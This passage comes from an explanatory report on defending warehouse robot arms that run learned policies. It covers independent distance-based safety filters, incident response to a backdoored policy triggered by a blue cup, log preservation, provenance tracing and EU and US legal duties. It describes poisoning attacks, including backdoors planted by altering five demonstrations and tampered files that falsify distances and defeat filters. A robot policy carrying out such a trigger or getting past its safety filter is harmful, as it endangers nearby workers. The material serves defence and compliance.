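But the filter does need the true distance. If the person is 0.8 m away and the filter receives a reading of 1.8 m, it allows the full 1.0 m/s, and the arm can reach the person in 0.8 seconds. The edited scaling file caused this same one-metre error, so if the policy and the filter both read distances through that file, one edit disables both.

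The filter therefore needs its own distance sensor, wired to its own computer, so that root access to the policy's computer isn't enough to feed it false readings or switch it off. Its settings also need to be signed, because raising λ from 1 to 4 would lift the speed limit at 0.8 m from 0.3 to 1.2 m/s, and the filter would again allow the full 1.0 m/s. Bao and colleagues found that a filter's guarantees hold only when its parameters suit the task and surroundings, so the approved values must also be right.

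Another option is to allow for false readings. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a filter designed to protect systems whose perception is under attack by accounting for uncertainty about the robot's state. In the example, a filter that allows for errors of up to 1 m would treat a reading of 1.8 m as 0.8 m and permit only 0.3 m/s. But it would also stop the arm whenever an accurate sensor showed someone 1.5 m away. Comparing readings from independent sensors can justify a smaller allowance.

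Some teams use a learned model to predict whether an action is safe. Liu and colleagues warn that a confidently wrong model can make a dangerous action appear certified. A distance sensor and a short formula are easier to check than a learned model.

### What filters cost and what they miss

A filter slows the arm near people even when the policy is working correctly. With the settings in the example, the arm takes about 1.1 seconds to close the distance to a worker from 0.8 m to 0.6 m, compared with 0.2 seconds at the requested 1.0 m/s. Picks will therefore take longer in a busy aisle.

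Filters can also make a policy less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that corrections can push the robot into situations that its demonstrations don't cover. Its remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) corrects a whole chunk of actions together, because VLAs plan in chunks, and shows a real arm going around a bottle and finishing its task. The warehouse company should run its release tests with the filter switched on, since the filter changes which situations the policy encounters.

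There is little direct evidence of how filters perform with deliberately altered policies. The closest experiment is by Zhang and colleagues, who planted backdoors in policies for two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, by altering five demonstrations. With the trigger present, the arms carried out the attacker's action, such as dropping a screw while lifting it, in 36 of 40 trials. Without the trigger, they completed 37 of 40 tasks. The attack kept every movement within the arms' joint, torque and force limits, so those limits gave no protection. Zhang and colleagues claim that the attack bypasses conventional safety filters, but they report no test with a separate filter, so the experiment doesn't show whether a distance filter would stop a backdoored arm from hitting someone. The formula suggests that it would, if the readings and settings are correct and the arm can brake in time.

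A distance filter does not stop an arm from dropping a glass bottle, inserting a battery the wrong way round or packing the wrong medicine. Specific rules can prevent some of these harms. For example, the gripper could be kept closed while the object is more than 5 cm above a surface, except to free a trapped hand. A barcode scanner at the packing station can catch the wrong item regardless of why the arm picked it. A blade can cut someone even at low speed and with little force, so the company would do better to keep blades off shelves that an arm running a learned policy can reach.

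## Responding to a compromised policy and meeting legal duties

Suppose the monitors raise alarms whenever a blue cup is in view. Staff watch the recordings and see arms reach past the ordered item to grab the cup, once close to a worker's hand. All 200 robots run version 15, so the company has to assume that any of them could do the same. The fleet makes about 12,500 picks an hour. If the cup appears by chance in one pick out of 10,000, each hour of delay brings one or two more dangerous movements, and an attacker who puts cups on shelves can cause far more.

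The company should respond in this order:

1. Bring every arm to a safe stop.
2. Isolate the robots from the network.
3. Copy their memory and logs.
4. Find out which bundle is affected and where the fault lies.
5. Revoke the version, or the key that signed it.
6. Restore a trusted policy.
7. Find the cause.
8. Test and release a corrected policy.

Restoring a policy before copying the memory would destroy evidence. If a robot arm relies on a remote server, isolating it before it has stopped could interrupt it halfway through a movement.

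### Stopping and isolating the robots

Cutting a robot's power can hurt someone. A suction gripper may drop its load, an arm without automatic brakes sinks under its own weight, and a two-legged robot may fall over. A 5 kg box that falls 1.5 m lands with about 74 joules, roughly 15 times the kinetic energy of a 10 kg arm moving at 1.0 m/s. A power cut also erases the memory that investigators need.

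Unless someone is in immediate danger, the conventional controller should put down the load, withdraw the arm and hold it still. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has similar requirements. A power or network failure must not make the machine drop what it is holding. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

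The company needs to authenticate any stop command it sends over the network, or an attacker could use the command to halt the fleet. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the Vision 60's internal Wi-Fi could send the robot's emergency stop command without logging in.

Once the arms have stopped moving, staff move the robots to a separate network that connects only to the server collecting evidence. They also suspend automatic releases, lock the accounts that could have changed version 15 and stop new recordings from entering the training set. If the attack might spread over Bluetooth, they have to switch Bluetooth off too.

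### Preserving the evidence

Responders copy memory first because it is lost when a robot restarts. If each robot has 64 GB, copying memory from all 200 robots at a combined 1 GB/s takes about 3.6 hours. To save time, the company can take full copies from the robots that misbehaved and a few that didn't, and collect only the hash of the loaded weights from the rest. An attacker with root access can make the copying program return false data, so logs already stored elsewhere may be more trustworthy.

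| Record | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|
| Bundle hash at loading, with the TPM's signed report | Which policy the robot loaded |
| Observations, including the exact instruction and joint readings | What the policy received |
| Actions the policy requested and actions the motors received | Whether something changed the actions on the way |
| Filter interventions and alarms | Which safeguards acted, and when |
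| Update and maintenance history | Who changed the robot before the event |

Pictures take up most of the space. A policy that uses one uncompressed 0.9 MB picture every 1.6 seconds processes about 16 GB in an eight-hour day. Compression can remove the faint pixel changes that some attacks use, so the company might keep the last seven days of pictures uncompressed, about 113 GB per camera, and lock the relevant part after an alarm.

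Each log entry should contain the hash of the previous one, and the robot should send entries to a separate server as it writes them. An attacker who later takes over the robot can forge new entries but can't change the earlier ones on the server.

### Locating the fault

Investigators can replay the recorded observations through a clean copy of version 15 on an isolated computer. Some VLAs, including π0, start each action from random numbers, so the log must also include those numbers, or the replay may differ for harmless reasons.

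| Finding | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's bundle hash differs from the manifest | Someone changed files on the robot | Look for the same change on other robots |
| The hash matches and the replay produces the same movement | The approved policy is faulty, or it received false observations | Compare the pictures with other sensors |
| The hash matches but the replay produces a different movement | Someone altered the memory or the actions in transit, or the log is incomplete | Examine the memory copy and the motor commands |

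If the replay reproduces the grab and the pictures are genuine, the fault is in the approved policy, and investigators can use its provenance records to decide where to look. In this example, they find misleading demonstrations in dataset D4, which came from the contractor.

| Item | Made from | Exposed to D4 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | Base model, datasets D1 to D3 | No |
| Version 13 | Version 12 and D4 | Directly |
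| Version 14 | Version 13 and D5 | Through version 13 |
| Dataset D6 | Recordings of robots running version 14 | Through version 14 |
| Version 15 | Version 12 and D6 | Through D6 |

A program can produce this list by finding every record that names D4, then every record that names an item found so far, and repeating until nothing new appears. The search finds version 15 only if the record for D6 lists the policy the robots were running. The company should withdraw all three exposed versions until it has tested them, even though exposure doesn't prove that a policy learned the backdoor.

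Returning to version 14 would probably bring back the same behaviour. If the fault were in the base model instead, even version 12 would be suspect.

### Revoking, restoring and releasing again

If the approvers signed a bad policy in good faith, the company should revoke the affected versions and keep the signing key. Revoking the key would also invalidate good bundles, including the one needed for recovery. If someone has stolen the key, the company uses its root keys to replace it and then signs the good bundles again. A robot that was switched off during the revocation must fetch the current revocation lists before its arm can move.

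The approvers can re-sign version 12 with a release counter of 16 so the robots accept it. The testers first check it with the blue cup and the current safety filter. Two robots then run it before the rest. If the attacker had root access, staff should reinstall each robot's whole system from a verified external device and replace its keys. If no learned policy is trustworthy, the company can use a conventional picking program or have people do the picking.

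The search for a cause continues after work resumes. The contractor's signature on D4 shows which account supplied it, but a thief may have used that account. The company then retrains the policy without D4 and D6, adds the cup to its release tests and looks for other triggers. The corrected policy goes through the usual staged release.

### Which legal duties apply, and when

| Date | What starts or ends |
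|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | US restrictions on new models of foreign-produced mobile robots |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The EU's Machinery Regulation applies |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| By 2 August 2028 | Further EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |
| 1 January 2029 | Earliest end of the US permission to update restricted robots |

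The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, according to Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation*. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change that date.

The Machinery Regulation also covers companies that build machines for their own use, so the warehouse company may have a manufacturer's duties even if it doesn't sell robots. If it bought the robots, replacing the supplier's policy could count as a "substantial modification". A change meets that definition only if, among other things, the supplier did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures.

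Manufacturers must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them from accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, including legitimate changes. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could cause a hazard.

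The European Union requires the log of interventions and safety software versions to cover five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. Both records are only for proving compliance to an authority, so the company should keep separate logs for its own investigations.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

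The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products on the EU market to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through a single website, described in Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notification for a severe incident.

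The final report needs a complete root-cause analysis, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. This could be difficult for a poisoned policy because, if restoring version 12 counts as a mitigating measure for an exploited vulnerability, the 14 days allowed for the report may start long before anyone has found the bad demonstrations. Good provenance records could determine whether the report meets this deadline.

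These reporting duties already apply to products that were on the market before the duties began, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains. The wider product duties will apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them. Stewards, the organisations that support open-source software, must start reporting on 11 December 2027, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

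Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* puts the maximum penalty for failing to report at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that only uses robots in its own warehouses probably has no reporting duty under this law, because the duty falls on whoever markets the product under their own name. It should still tell its supplier quickly, since the supplier's 24-hour deadline starts when it becomes aware of the problem.

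### The US restrictions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. In July 2026 it stopped authorising new models of foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", which the FCC (2026) describes as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds. The Department of War can exempt a device. Companies may keep their existing robots and still buy models the FCC had already authorised.

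In *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, Morrison Foerster expects the definition to cover mobile warehouse robots that navigate autonomously but not arms bolted to a factory floor. The warehouse company should therefore ask where a robot was made before ordering a new model.

The restrictions would also have blocked security patches for robots already in use. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) permits software updates that mitigate harm to consumers. An update that corrects the blue-cup fault in the policy should qualify, but one that only makes the robot pick faster might not. Companies should ask the FCC before they rely on the waiver for a speed-only update.

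### What the standards add

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they give manufacturers a recognised way to show good practice. ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots and the systems built around them, now includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. The safety assessment for the warehouse arm should therefore consider the possibility that an attacker changes the policy or its speed limits.

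IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers secure development, including threat modelling, testing and security updates. Part 4-2 covers the security of individual components, including their logins, logs and the integrity of their software and information. Part 3-3 sets requirements for whole systems, with higher security levels for protection against more capable attackers.

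A European standard on protecting machinery against corruption was still a draft in March 2026. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists logging and evidence collection among the draft's uses, and those three parts of IEC 62443 among the related standards. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must assess risks against current technical standards until official standards for the Machinery Regulation exist.

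### Weights, rewards and training data

The Machinery Regulation's phrase "software and data" is broad enough to include weights and scaling files if safe operation depends on them. The Regulation's definition of source code fits weights badly because it requires source code to be understandable to humans. An authority that received the source code could inspect the program that loads the policy but would learn little about what the policy does.

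The regulation covers rewards and training data less clearly. They usually stay on the company's computers, while the requirement to collect evidence applies to software installed on the machine. If someone lowers the reward's safety weight from 5 to 3 before training, the robot's log will show only the upload of an approved policy. The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the one-year recording duty applies to a policy that stops learning before release.

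The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap. According to Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an incident is severe if it harms a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or leads to malicious code. Altered weights on a robot plausibly meet the first test. A backdoor from poisoned demonstrations is harder to classify because the robot correctly protects and runs the file that the manufacturer signed. A manufacturer with evidence of an attack would be wise to send the early warning anyway.

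Part of this gap should close by August 2028. The European Union requires new machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 15 of the act mentions poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components. The new rules will cover a policy only if it qualifies as high-risk. One condition is that it is a safety component, which includes any AI component whose failure would endanger people. A manufacturer with a good independent safety filter might argue that its policy can't endanger anyone and so falls outside the rules.

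### Evidence for each duty

| Duty or standard | Evidence a manufacturer could show |
|---|---|
| Protect critical software and data (Machinery Regulation) | Signed manifest, and a test in which the robot rejects an altered scaling file |
| Identify installed software (Machinery Regulation) | TPM report with the bundle hash |
| Record changes (Machinery Regulation) | Linked log entries on a separate server, and five years of update history |
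| Stay safe when power fails (Machinery Regulation) | Results of power-cut tests with a loaded gripper |
| Report on time (Cyber Resilience Act) | Record of when staff became aware, and copies of each report |
| Meet the US import rules (FCC) | Production records, earlier authorisation or an exemption |
| Consider cyber threats to safety (ISO 10218) | Risk assessment that includes an altered policy |
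| Develop and maintain products securely (IEC 62443) | Threat model, code reviews, security tests and patch records |

None of the items in the table would show that training was free of tampering. A manufacturer can add provenance records, the approved reward function and the release test report, even where no law clearly requires them.

### Arguments for and against binding rules

Buyers can't judge a policy's security by looking at its weights, so a manufacturer can save money by neglecting it. Voluntary effort has left many known flaws unfixed, with confirmed fixes for only half of the robot-specific records in the Robotic Hacking Community's database. Reporting deadlines and fines give manufacturers a reason to act, and a report from one customer's warehouse can help protect other customers that use the same base model.

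Compliance also costs money, which is harder on small firms. Help Net Security notes that the reporting website has no interface for automatic submissions, so staff must fill in a form for every event. The EU cited late standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Koetsier cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that the US restrictions cut US humanoid revenue by 58% and send Chinese robots to Europe.

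Researchers also object that a university that buys an ordinary commercial robot may not qualify for the Machinery Regulation's exemption, which covers machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. The US restrictions could also keep new foreign robot models away from the people who look for flaws in them. But research use also carries risks. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes a quadruped that connected to a China-based cloud tunnel and was found on the networks of MIT, Princeton and other universities.

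Requiring signed updates, change logs and incident reports is better justified than restricting robots by country, because these requirements address specific weaknesses in any manufacturer's robot. The FCC's rule may reduce a foreign government's access to robots, but a US-made robot can run a poisoned base model just as easily as a foreign one.
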